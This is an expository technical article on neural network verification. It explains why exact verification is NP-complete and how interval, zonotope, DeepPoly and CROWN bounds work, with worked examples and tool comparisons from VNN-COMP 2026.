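# Precision and scale in neural network verification: DeepPoly, CROWN, branch and bound, and the limits of proof

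## What does a neural network verifier prove, and why is an exact answer expensive?

Neural network verification means trying to prove, by computation, that a trained network's output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Testing is weaker because it checks only some of those inputs. The unchecked inputs matter because a change to an image too slight for a person to notice can change the class that a network assigns to it. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example, and a program that searches for one an attack. An attack can fail to find an adversarial example even when one exists.

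In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) measured how often an attack misses adversarial examples that exist. They tested a classifier of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images, and let every pixel change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. A strong attack found a misclassified version of 39.22% of the test images. An exact solver found one for 48.98%, so almost one test image in ten had an adversarial example that the attack missed.

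Most of the networks discussed below are feed-forward networks with ReLU activations. Numbers enter at an input layer and pass through hidden layers to an output layer. Each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant (its bias) and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed. The output layer usually omits the ReLU. In a classifier, it holds one score per class, and the highest score gives the predicted class. Everything in such a network except the ReLUs is linear, and linear problems are easy to solve, so the difficulty comes from the ReLUs.

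A verifier receives a network f, an input region X and an output condition P, and must decide whether f(x) satisfies P for all x in X. In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) write this as the implication that, for every x, if x meets the precondition, then f(x) meets the postcondition. Both conditions are usually linear inequalities. A single x in X whose output violates P is a counterexample and refutes the property. A network, region, condition and time limit together form a verification instance. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) use these instances to compare tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

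Somebody has to specify X and P, but for many tasks nobody can write down the condition they really want. Ehlers (2017) points out in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* that it is so hard to define formally what separates a 2 from a 7 in all common handwriting that people train a network instead. They can still require that images close to a given 2 also be classified as a 2. This property is called local robustness. Take an input x0 of class c and a perturbation radius ε, and let X contain every valid input that differs from x0 by at most ε in each coordinate. For any other class j, the margin is f_c(x) − f_j(x), the score of the correct class minus the score of class j. The network is locally robust at x0 if all these margins are positive throughout X. With ten digits there are nine margins to check. Each is a linear function of the scores, so an engineer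 can add it to the network as an extra output. The verifier then has to determine whether that output can be zero or negative anywhere in the box X.

### Sound, complete, and "unknown"

A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. A proof from an unsound verifier can't be relied on, but many useful verifiers give up completeness for speed.

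Incomplete verifiers work with an over-approximation, a set with a simple description that contains every output the network can produce on X and usually some it cannot. The simplest kind is given by two numbers, which *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) defines as a lower and an upper bound between which f(x) lies for every x in the input box. If everything in the over-approximation satisfies P, then so does every real output, and the property holds. If some of it violates P, the violating part may contain only outputs that the network never produces, so the verifier has neither a proof nor a counterexample and returns "unknown".

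On the digit classifier above, the best earlier incomplete method could show only that the network lacked robustness on at most 62.49% of the test images, while the true figure was 48.98%. The network was robust on the 13.5% of images between those figures, but the method could not prove it. A complete verifier can prove it if it runs to the end. In practice it has a time limit, so it also leaves some instances undecided, as Tjeng and colleagues observe. Unlike an incomplete method, it will settle more of them if the user extends the limit.

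### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, f = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2).

A quick way to bound f is to treat the two neurons separately. Neither z1 nor z2 can exceed 2, so each ReLU returns a value between 0 and 2, and f lies between 0 and 4. This bound is sound, and it proves the property f ≤ 5. It does not prove f ≤ 3 or f ≤ 1, because the interval reaches up to 4. The verdict is therefore "unknown" for both, even though f ≤ 3 is true and f ≤ 1 is false (the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 gives 2). The bound is loose because it does not account for both neurons sharing the same x2, which must be 1 for z1 to equal 2 and −1 for z2 to equal 2.

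We find the exact answer by going through the cases. Each ReLU is either on (it passes its input through) or off (it returns zero). With both settings fixed, f is a linear function on a polygon, so it reaches its maximum at a corner.

| z1 | z2 | Inputs with this pattern | f on them | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≥ −x2 | 2·x1 | 2, wherever x1 = 1 |
| on | off | x2 ≥ x1 and x2 ≥ −x1 | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
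| off | on | x2 ≤ x1 and x2 ≤ −x1 | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 ≤ −x2 | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is 2, half the quick bound. Knowing it is enough to decide whether f ≤ t for any t, but finding it requires solving four small linear problems instead of doing one piece of arithmetic.

Both neurons needed two cases because both are unstable, meaning their inputs can be positive or negative within the region. If x1 runs only from 0.5 to 1 and x2 from −0.25 to 0.25, z1 and z2 stay above zero, so both neurons are stable, f is 2·x1, and one case suffices. A stable neuron adds no cases, but each unstable one can double the number, so k unstable neurons give up to 2^k cases. Ten unstable neurons give up to 1,024 cases, and 300 give up to about 2 × 10^90.

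Many of the 2^k patterns may have no input that produces them. In a single hidden layer fed by two inputs, each neuron switches along a straight line, and k lines cut the plane into at most 1 + k + k(k−1)/2 pieces, which is 56 for ten neurons. But networks that take images have hundreds of inputs or more, and once there are at least as many inputs as neurons, all 2^k patterns can occur.

### Why the general problem is NP-complete

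Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, gave the standard reason to doubt that a cleverer method could avoid the enumeration. Searching for a counterexample means deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs. They argued that this problem is NP-complete. Its "yes" answers are quick to check, and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem with that property. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Proving that there is no counterexample is the complementary problem and is no easier.

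The argument shows how to disguise a logic puzzle as a network. In the puzzle, 3-SAT, one has a list of clauses, each of which joins three statements with "or", where a statement is a variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Write true as 1 and false as 0. Then "not x" is 1 − x, and a clause with statements a, b and c becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c).

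If all three are 0, this gives 0. If at least one is 1, it gives exactly 1, because the ReLU stops any additional 1s from counting. The m clause outputs add up to m exactly when the whole formula is true.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give an example with three clauses: (X0 or X1 or X2), (not X0 or X1 or not X2), and (not X1 or X2 or X3). Setting X1 and X2 to 1 and the others to 0 makes every clause return 1, for a total of 3. Setting X0 and X2 to 1 and the others to 0 makes the middle clause return 0, for a total of 2. The output reaches m, the number of clauses, only when every clause is satisfied, so a verifier that could always decide quickly whether the output can reach m would solve 3-SAT quickly.

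The remaining obstacle is that network inputs are real numbers, and linear constraints cannot restrict them to 0 and 1. The original proof added a small piece of network to each input, meant to force it close to 0 or 1, but Sälzer and Lange found that it allows every value between them. That version of the construction fails because if every input is 1/2, then every statement, negated or not, equals 1/2, every clause sums to 3/2 and returns 1, and every formula appears satisfiable. Their replacement computes ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2, which is zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

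Sälzer and Lange also repaired the other half of the proof, which shows that "yes" answers are quick to check. Katz and colleagues had proposed guessing an input and running the network on it, but they didn't show that a suitable input has a short description. Sälzer and Lange instead guess the on/off pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU, and check the rest with linear programming, the standard method for optimising a linear function under linear constraints. The theorem therefore stands, in a stronger form. The problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so the hardness doesn't depend on having many layers. It is solvable in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, because one can then try every pattern, as in the table above.

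VNN-COMP 2026 used this construction in a benchmark of 100 random 3-SAT formulas written as ReLU networks, half of them satisfiable, with up to 100 variables and five clauses per variable. Ladner and colleagues say the benchmark is meant to check the verifiers themselves, because the right verdict is known in advance.

### Early exact solvers, and what they found on trained networks

The first exact methods came from logic and operations research. Solvers for satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combine a search over true/false choices with a procedure for arithmetic. They can treat a ReLU with input z and output y as two alternatives: z ≥ 0 and y = z, or z ≤ 0 and y = 0. General-purpose solvers performed poorly when there were many ReLUs. Ehlers cites earlier work on networks of 6 and 26 nodes. Reluplex, the solver that Katz and colleagues built, temporarily lets a ReLU's input and output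 disagree, repairs the mismatch by adjusting values, and splits into two cases only when the same ReLU keeps needing repair. Given four hours for each of eight simple queries about networks with 300 ReLUs, Reluplex solved all eight, while the best general SMT solvers solved two. Ehlers's tool, Planet, searches directly over the ReLUs' on/off settings and uses a linear over-approximation of the network to discard impossible combinations early. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) note in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that both tools also identify which combination of choices caused a contradiction and rule it out elsewhere in the search.

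Mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers, reaches the same end by a different encoding. If z lies between bounds l < 0 and u > 0, Tjeng and colleagues replace y = ReLU(z) with four inequalities and a switch a that is 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

For z1 in the small network, l = −2 and u = 2. With a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y = 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. With a = 1, the second and fourth force y = z. A stable neuron needs no switch. Their solver was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the smallest adversarial change to an image, and it handled a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs.

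That last figure looks odd beside an NP-completeness theorem, but there is no conflict. The theorem concerns the worst instances that anyone could construct. It leaves open how long a verifier needs for a particular trained network and a particular small box. Tjeng and colleagues reported averages for several digit classifiers at ε = 0.1, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per image:

| Network | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Rival classes ruled out by bounds alone (of 9) | Time |
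|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, trained against attacks | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 136 s |
| One hidden layer, trained for a different kind of proof | 500 | 298 | 0 | 312 s |

The smallest network had the longest average solving time, and even that average is an understatement because the solver ran out of time on about 16% of its images. The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures and differ only in their training, yet one took nearly forty times as long as the other. Total size clearly does not determine solving time. The number of unstable neurons predicts it better, but not perfectly. The network in the last row, with 298 unstable neurons, took longer than the one with 546 in the third row,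 where bounds had already ruled out a third of the rival classes.

Solvers also examine far fewer than 2^k cases on instances like these. For the network with 121 unstable neurons, the median number of search steps was zero, because solving the first linear problem was enough to get an answer. Katz and colleagues similarly found that in Reluplex, splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs often determined the states of all the others.

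None of this guarantees success on the next network. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove. They also report a run of α,β-CROWN, the winning tool of 2026, on 60,000 robustness properties of six image classifiers. It failed to finish within 1,000 seconds on 2,994 properties, about 5% of the total, and on 14% of those for one classifier. All six classifiers had received training meant to make them provably robust, so these were favourable cases.

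The number of neurons that count as unstable also depends on the verifier. The verifier needs guaranteed bounds on a neuron's input before it can treat that neuron as stable. If those bounds are too wide, it will split on neurons that never actually switch.

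## How do intervals, zonotopes, DeepPoly and CROWN bound a network's output?

A verifier gets guaranteed bounds on a neuron by following the whole input region through the network instead of one input at a time. It encloses the region in a simple shape, computes another simple shape that contains everything the first layer can produce from it, and repeats this for each layer up to the output. The choice of shape determines how tight the bounds are and how much computation they take. On the two-neuron network above, where f actually lies between 0 and 2, intervals give [0, 4], zonotopes give [−1, 3], and the linear bounds of DeepPoly and CROWN give [0, 3] or [−2, 3].

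The underlying theory, abstract interpretation, comes from program analysis, which uses it to reason about every run of a program at once. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) applied it to neural networks. An abstract domain is a family of shapes, each of which a computer can store as a list of numbers called an abstract element. The set of points that an element a describes is its concretisation, γ(a). For intervals, a is a list of lower and upper bounds, and γ(a) is the box between them.

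An abstract transformer F# does to descriptions what a network layer F does to points. It is sound if, as Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, write the condition,

F(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(F#(a)) for every element a.

A layer's transformer is sound if its output shape contains the layer's result for every point in the input shape. When every layer has a sound transformer, applying them in turn gives a sound enclosure of the network's output, because each shape contains every value that the next layer can receive. Proving a verifier sound therefore takes one short proof per type of layer. Soundness alone doesn't make the bounds useful, because a transformer that always returned "anything between minus and plus infinity" would also be sound.

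### Intervals

Interval bound propagation stores two numbers per neuron. Suppose a layer computes Wx + b, and each coordinate of x lies between known values x_lo and x_hi. A positive weight gives its smallest contribution at the smallest input, and a negative weight at the largest, which leads to the rule that Boetius and colleagues use:

lower = max(0, W)·x_lo + min(0, W)·x_hi + b

upper = max(0, W)·x_hi + min(0, W)·x_lo + b

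ReLU never decreases, so it turns an interval [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

In the running example, these rules give z1 and z2 in [−2, 2] and f in [0, 4], the same bound on f as the quick one found earlier.

Each of these steps gives the smallest possible box, but the result is still twice as wide as it needs to be. The pairs (z1, z2) that the network can produce form a diamond with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). Its area is 8, while the box around it has area 16. The upper bound of 4 comes from the corner (2, 2), which is in the box but outside the diamond.

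The looseness of interval bounds can compound with depth even without ReLUs. Applying the layer that maps (a, b) to (a + b, a − b) twice gives (2a, 2b), so inputs in [−1, 1] give outputs in [−2, 2]. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] after the first layer and [−4, 4] after the second. Each pair of layers doubles the true range and quadruples the computed one, so after ten pairs the bounds are 1,024 times too wide.

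In return, bounding a layer with intervals takes only a small multiple of the arithmetic that the network needs to process one input. This is also why some researchers train networks specifically to have tight interval bounds.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope records which inputs each neuron depends on. It writes every value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, called noise symbols, each of which lies between −1 and 1:

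v = α0 + α1·ε1 + α2·ε2 + … + αp·εp

The range of such an expression is α0 plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the other coefficients. For the running network, x1 = ε1 and x2 = ε2, so z1 = ε1 + ε2 and z2 = ε1 − ε2. Each still ranges over [−2, 2], but because they share symbols, z1 + z2 simplifies to 2ε1, which gives the correct range [−2, 2] instead of the [−4, 4] that intervals give. The set of pairs (z1, z2) that these expressions allow is exactly the diamond. In general, zonotopes lose no precision in a linear layer. If M is the matrix of coefficients and c the vector of centres, the layer maps M to WM and c to Wc + b.

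An unstable ReLU is not linear, so here the zonotope has to approximate. The usual approach is to enclose the graph of y = ReLU(z), for z between l < 0 and u > 0, in a strip between two parallel lines of slope λ. The lower line is y = λz, which never rises above the ReLU as long as λ is between 0 and 1. The upper line is y = λz + h. Because ReLU is convex, this line lies above the graph everywhere if it does so at the two ends. At z = l this requires h ≥ −λl, and at z = u it requires h ≥ (1 − λ)u. The first requirement grows with λ and the second shrinks, so the smallest possible h occurs where they are equal:

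λ = u/(u − l), h = −ul/(u − l)

Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2018), in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, derived this strip and proved that it has the smallest area of any that changes only the one neuron. To store it, they put the centre line halfway up the strip and add one new noise symbol for the position within it:

y = λz + h/2 + (h/2)·ε_new

In the running network l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = 1/2 and h = 1. Then

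ReLU(z1) = 0.5·ε1 + 0.5·ε2 + 0.5 + 0.5·ε3

ReLU(z2) = 0.5·ε1 − 0.5·ε2 + 0.5 + 0.5·ε4

f = ε1 + 0.5·ε3 + 0.5·ε4 + 1

The two ε2 terms cancel, and f lies between 1 − 2 = −1 and 1 + 2 = 3. Compared with intervals, the upper bound improves from 4 to 3, but the lower bound worsens from 0, which is exact, to −1. Near z = l the strip includes negative values, which a ReLU cannot output and the interval rule excludes. Neither domain is always tighter, so a tool can run both and keep the better bound at each end.

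A smaller input region can remove part of the error. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two neurons as an example, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Now z1 is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing, and only z2, which ranges over [−1, 1], needs a new symbol. With the minimal strip the output range is [0, 2.5], against a true range of [0, 2]. The paper gives [0, 3] because its example uses an error coefficient of 0.5, where the minimal strip needs only 0.25. That bound is sound but no tighter than the one from intervals.

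Gehr and colleagues' tool, AI2, used zonotopes before this ReLU transformer existed. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) describes AI2 as a general method for analyzing fully connected, convolutional and max-pooling layers. AI2 handled ReLU with the zonotope join, which encloses two zonotopes in a third. Singh and colleagues found the join slow and imprecise, and replaced it with the strip in their tool, DeepZ. Computing the strip takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols, and DeepZ can process all neurons in a layer in parallel. DeepZ verified 97% of the properties it tried on a digit classifier with 88,500 hidden units at ε = 0.1, in 133 seconds on average.

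### One line above and one line below

The upper edge of the zonotope strip is the line through the ReLU's two end points, (l, 0) and (u, u). No other straight line above the graph is lower throughout. The lower edge is less well chosen, because its slope has to match that of the upper edge. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, removed that restriction. Their methods, CROWN and DeepPoly, keep one linear upper bound and one linear lower bound for each neuron, and the two slopes can differ. For an unstable ReLU the bounds are

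a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ a ≤ 1.

Any a in that range is sound, because a·z is at most z for positive z and at most 0 for negative z. Both papers choose the a that leaves the smallest area between the lines. The area changes linearly with a, so the best value is always 0 or 1. Slope 0 leaves a triangle of area u(u − l)/2, and slope 1 leaves one of area −l(u − l)/2. A neuron therefore gets slope 0 if its range is mostly negative and slope 1 if it is mostly positive. With l = −3 and u = 1, for instance, slope 0 leaves an area of 2, while the zonotope strip has an area of 3.

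Keeping both lower lines would give even tighter bounds, since ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z both hold. Singh and colleagues explain that DeepPoly keeps only one to limit the number of constraints. In the running network, two lower lines for each ReLU would give four lower bounds on f, namely 0, z1, z2 and z1 + z2. A neuron that adds up p unstable ReLUs would have 2^p lower bounds. With one line on each side, DeepPoly needs only two constraints per neuron, whereas general polyhedra, the most precise of the classical domains, can need exponentially many.

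### Backward substitution

A linear bound on a neuron refers to the neurons before it, so the verifier still has to turn it into numbers. The quick way is to insert the interval bounds of the previous layer, but this repeats the mistake of interval arithmetic. DeepPoly and CROWN instead replace each neuron in the expression with its own linear bound, and continue backwards until only the network's inputs remain. For the upper bound on f, with l = −2 and u = 2 at both neurons, this gives

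f = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)

≤ (0.5·z1 + 1) + (0.5·z2 + 1)

= 0.5·(x1 + x2) + 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 2

= x1 + 2.

Since x1 is at most 1, f is at most 3. This matches the zonotope result because both methods use the same upper line. The lower bound depends on the slope a:

f ≥ a·z1 + a·z2 = 2a·x1 ≥ −2a

Slope 0 gives f ≥ 0, which is exact. Slope 1 gives f ≥ −2. The zonotope's slope of 1/2 gives −1, as before.

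The sign of each coefficient determines which line to use. Suppose a second neuron in the next layer has input ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2). For its upper bound, we use the upper line for ReLU(z1) and the lower line for ReLU(z2), because subtracting a smaller value gives a larger result. If the lower line has slope 0, the upper bound is 0.5·z1 + 1 = 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1, which is at most 2. The same method gives a lower bound of −2, and both bounds are exact.

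Once the expression contains only inputs, its extreme values follow from a formula. If the upper bound is c·x + d and the region is a box of radius ε around x0, the maximum is

c·x0 + ε·(|c1| + |c2| + …) + d.

The values for f are c = (1, 0), x0 = (0, 0), ε = 1 and d = 2, so the formula again gives 3. Zhang and colleagues also give the formula for regions that limit the total change or the straight-line distance from x0, with a different norm in place of the sum of absolute values.

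The verifier can't choose the lines for a ReLU until it knows l and u, so it has to run a backward pass for every layer in turn. Each pass uses lines chosen from earlier bounds, so tighter bounds in early layers improve the bounds in later layers. Suppose the next layer contains a neuron with input f − 3.5. Intervals put this input between −3.5 and 0.5, so the neuron counts as unstable. The upper bound of 3 on f shows that the input never exceeds −0.5, so the neuron is always off and needs no approximation.

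Singh and colleagues continue the running network in this way, as the first part of a larger example. They add a second ReLU layer with inputs s = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) and t = ReLU(z1) − ReLU(z2), and two outputs:

o1 = ReLU(s) + ReLU(t) + 1, o2 = ReLU(t)

The property to prove is that o1 always exceeds o2. DeepPoly bounds o1 by [1, 5.5] and o2 by [0, 2], and because these ranges overlap, they don't prove the property. If the verifier instead bounds o1 − o2 as a single expression, the two ReLU(t) terms cancel before any approximation, leaving ReLU(s) + 1. This lies in [1, 4], so the property holds. This is the practical reason for adding margins such as o1 − o2 to a network as extra outputs, which Zhang and colleagues also recommend for CROWN.

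### Two traditions, nearly one method

CROWN and DeepPoly appeared within about two months of each other. CROWN came from machine learning, as a successor to Fast-Lin, a method for computing a radius within which no adversarial example can exist. DeepPoly came from programming-language research, and the DeepPoly paper describes it as a combination of polyhedra and intervals, both standard domains for analysing software. The two methods are described in different vocabulary, but they do almost the same calculation on a ReLU network.

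This follows largely from using a single line on each side of the ReLU, which fixes the best upper line and leaves only the lower line's slope to choose. Minimising the area between the lines then gives a lower slope of 0 or 1. Making the lines parallel instead gives the older methods. Zhang and colleagues point out that CROWN with a lower slope of a = u/(u − l) is exactly Fast-Lin, and Singh and colleagues note that Fast-Lin and DeepZ have the same precision on fully connected ReLU networks. Fast-Lin substitutes backwards and DeepZ carries noise symbols forwards, but they arrive at the same bounds because they use the same two parallel lines at every neuron.

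The slope rules of CROWN and DeepPoly differ only when u = −l. The two areas are then equal, and DeepPoly takes slope 0 while CROWN takes slope 1. Both neurons in the running network have u = −l, so DeepPoly gives the bounds [0, 3], while CROWN's rule, applied exactly, gives [−2, 3]. Slope 1 is better for some other properties. For example, it immediately proves the true property f ≥ 2·x1, because its lower bound on f is 2·x1. Slope 0 proves only f ≥ 0, which is not enough when x1 is positive. The best slope therefore depends on the property, which an area rule applied to one neuron at a time can't take into account. Later versions of CROWN tune the slopes to the property.

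Rounding is a more serious difference. The proofs above assume real numbers, but computers round after every operation, and a bound that is even slightly off in the wrong direction is no longer guaranteed. DeepPoly and DeepZ account for this by replacing each coefficient with a small interval and rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. CROWN's theorem covers only exact arithmetic. Singh and colleagues criticized Fast-Lin and Reluplex as unsound for floating-point arithmetic.

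The methods also differ on curved activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, which rise in an S-shape between two limits. When the input range includes both signs, DeepPoly draws its lower line through the curve's left end point and its upper line through the right one, and gives both lines the smaller of the curve's slopes at those two points. CROWN's upper line starts at the left end point and touches the curve further right, at a point found by binary search. Its lower line is built the same way from the right end point. For tanh on [−1, 1], the DeepPoly lines are 0.68 apart and the CROWN lines 0.11, so CROWN's enclosure has about a sixth of the area. However, DeepPoly's lines are exact at the two extremes of the output, while CROWN's upper line reaches 0.87 at an input of 1, where tanh is 0.76.

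Zhang and colleagues also show how to use quadratic bounds instead of linear ones, and they say that leaky ReLU and other activations fit the same framework. Singh and colleagues add a rule for max pooling, which takes the largest of several neurons. If one input's lower bound exceeds the upper bounds of all the others, the output equals that input. Otherwise, DeepPoly bounds the output below by the input with the highest lower bound, and above by a constant, the largest of the inputs' upper bounds.

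The program-analysis background also helped with image rotation. Rotating an image is a short program that computes each new pixel as a weighted average of old ones. Singh and colleagues ran interval analysis on that program to bound every pixel over a range of angles, then passed the resulting box to DeepPoly. The box was too loose for wide ranges, so they cut the range into small pieces and proved robustness on each one separately. They describe this as the first proof that a network was robust to rotations with this kind of averaging.

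### What each method costs

For a network with L layers of n neurons each, interval arithmetic needs on the order of L·n² operations, because each layer is a multiplication by an n-by-n matrix. Singh and colleagues calculate that backward substitution takes up to L·n² operations for a single neuron. Repeating it for all L·n neurons takes on the order of L²·n³ operations, which is also the figure Zhang and colleagues give for CROWN. Doubling the depth doubles the number of operations for intervals and quadruples it for linear bounds. Doubling the width multiplies the number by four for intervals and by eight for linear bounds.

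A zonotope analysis takes on the order of L·n²·p operations, where p is the number of noise symbols. There is one symbol for each input and one for each unstable neuron so far, so in the worst case p approaches L·n and the operation count also reaches L²·n³. The count can be much lower when most neurons are stable. On the small, provably trained convolutional network of Tjeng and colleagues, which has 784 inputs, a zonotope analysis that found the same 121 unstable ReLUs would need about 900 symbols, compared with nearly 5,600 if every ReLU were unstable.

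| Domain | Stored for each neuron | Operations, up to a constant | Range of f (true range [0, 2]) | Entrants in VNN-COMP 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | Two numbers | L·n² | [0, 4] | Agate |
| Zonotopes | A centre and p coefficients | L·n²·p, at most about L²·n³ | [−1, 3] | CORA, PyRAT |
| Linear bounds | Two linear functions | L²·n³ | [0, 3] with slope 0, [−2, 3] with slope 1 | α,β-CROWN, Bright, SuperSimple |

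All of these methods run in polynomial time, unlike exact enumeration with its 2^k cases. A user can reduce computation further by accepting looser bounds. Singh and colleagues point out that DeepPoly can stop the substitution partway and insert interval bounds there, or carry it all the way back only for selected neurons. If intervals already show that a neuron is stable, DeepPoly can handle its ReLU exactly without tighter bounds.

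Operation counts understate how practical backward substitution is, because it suits graphics processors (GPUs), which are fast at doing the same arithmetic on large blocks of numbers. The verifier can stack the expressions for all neurons in a layer into one matrix and substitute backward through the network for all of them at once. Each step is then a matrix multiplication followed by a choice of bounding line, made independently for each entry. The method doesn't need a general-purpose optimisation solver, whose work is much harder to parallelise.

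GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly that also uses interval analysis, is as precise as the original and much faster on most networks, according to *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2021). It is no faster on networks trained against attacks.

auto_LiRPA, the library on which α,β-CROWN is built, is probably the most widely used implementation of linear bounds today. It runs on GPUs through PyTorch, a standard toolkit for training networks. According to its developers' description, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, it can bound convolutional, pooling, residual and recurrent layers, Transformers and trigonometric functions. The original CROWN paper covered fully connected networks with one activation function after each layer. auto_LiRPA applies a bounding rule at each operation, so it can handle general computation graphs, in which values can branch and rejoin.

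### The original experiments and the tools of 2026

Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on fully connected classifiers for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They measured the largest radius at which the bounds could still rule out a chosen wrong class. There is no direct formula for this radius, because changing ε changes every l and u and therefore every line, so they found it by binary search. On one processor core, averaged over 100 images:

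| Network | Fast-Lin radius | Fast-Lin time | CROWN radius | CROWN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.00823 | 1.5 s | 0.00997 | 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | 0.00134 | 9.0 s | 0.00169 | 16.7 s |

Choosing the lower slope separately for each neuron raised the certified radius by 21% and 26%, but took about twice as long. Replacing ReLU with tanh, sigmoid or arctan increased the running time by roughly a fifth. On the largest network in the study, which had six layers of 2,048 neurons, CROWN took about a minute per image. Reluplex was feasible only on the smallest networks.

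The DeepPoly experiments used a different measure, the share of images that a tool could prove robust at a given ε. Singh and colleagues compared DeepPoly with AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ on an MNIST network of 610 hidden units, running each on a single thread. DeepPoly proved the most properties and was the fastest. DeepZ matched Fast-Lin's precision at up to 2.5 times the speed, and AI2 was the least precise and the slowest. The largest networks in the study were convolutional, with 88,500 hidden units for MNIST and 62,464 for CIFAR-10. Each paper used its own networks and radii, so the timings can't be compared directly.

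None of these domains has displaced the others. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN and Bright combined GPU-based linear bounds with branch and bound, which splits undecided problems into cases. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, ran an attack, then CROWN, then CROWN with tuned slopes, and stopped if none of them settled the question. CORA propagated batches of zonotopes on a GPU. PyRAT used several kinds of zonotope, and its developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. Agate split the input region into boxes small enough for plain interval bounds to work.

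NNV and nnenum used star sets, which resemble zonotopes but allow extra linear constraints on the noise symbols. n2v, a successor to NNV, offered star sets, zonotopes and boxes. Vibecheck combined zonotopes, star sets and linear bounds with tuned slopes.

Extra constraints make the shape tighter. In the running network, adding ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z for each neuron to the zonotope would raise the lower bound on f from −1 to 0. But the verifier could then no longer compute the range as a sum of absolute values and would have to solve a linear program instead.

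Debbas and colleagues measured this trade-off on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, though they bounded the error from storing a network's weights at lower precision rather than the network's output. Their plain zonotopes were nearly 300 times faster on average than an earlier tool that uses linear symbolic bounds. With constraints added, the zonotopes were still faster than that tool and gave error bounds 70–85% narrower at the two smallest input radii. At larger radii, the linear bounds were tighter.

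## How much tighter can the bounds be made without splitting the problem?

On the running example, DeepPoly and CROWN give an upper bound of 3 for f, while the true maximum is 2. Splitting neurons into cases would close the gap, but each split can double the work, so it helps to tighten the bounds first. A verifier can adjust the free slopes in its lower lines, which takes only some extra backward passes. It can also use relaxations that cover several values at once, which usually take far more computation.

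### Tuning the slopes to the property

The lower line a·z is sound for every slope a from 0 to 1. CROWN and DeepPoly choose each neuron's slope separately, by comparing areas. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) instead searches for the slopes that give the best bound on the property itself. The paper writes these slopes as α, and its method is now called α-CROWN.

A network with one input shows the effect:

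y = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1), with x between −1 and 1.

Since x + 1 is never negative, the second ReLU changes nothing, and y = 2·ReLU(x) − x − 1. The first ReLU is unstable. Replacing it with its lower line gives

y ≥ (2a − 1)·x − 1 ≥ −1 − |2a − 1|.

Slope 0 and slope 1 both give a lower bound of −2. Slope 1/2 gives −1, which is the true minimum because y equals |x| − 1 on this interval. DeepPoly's rule picks slope 0 here and CROWN's picks slope 1, and neither improves on plain intervals. A zonotope would use slope 1/2 and find the true minimum, but slope 0 was better on the running network. The neurons in both examples have u = −l, so a verifier can't determine which slope to use from the proportions of the triangle.

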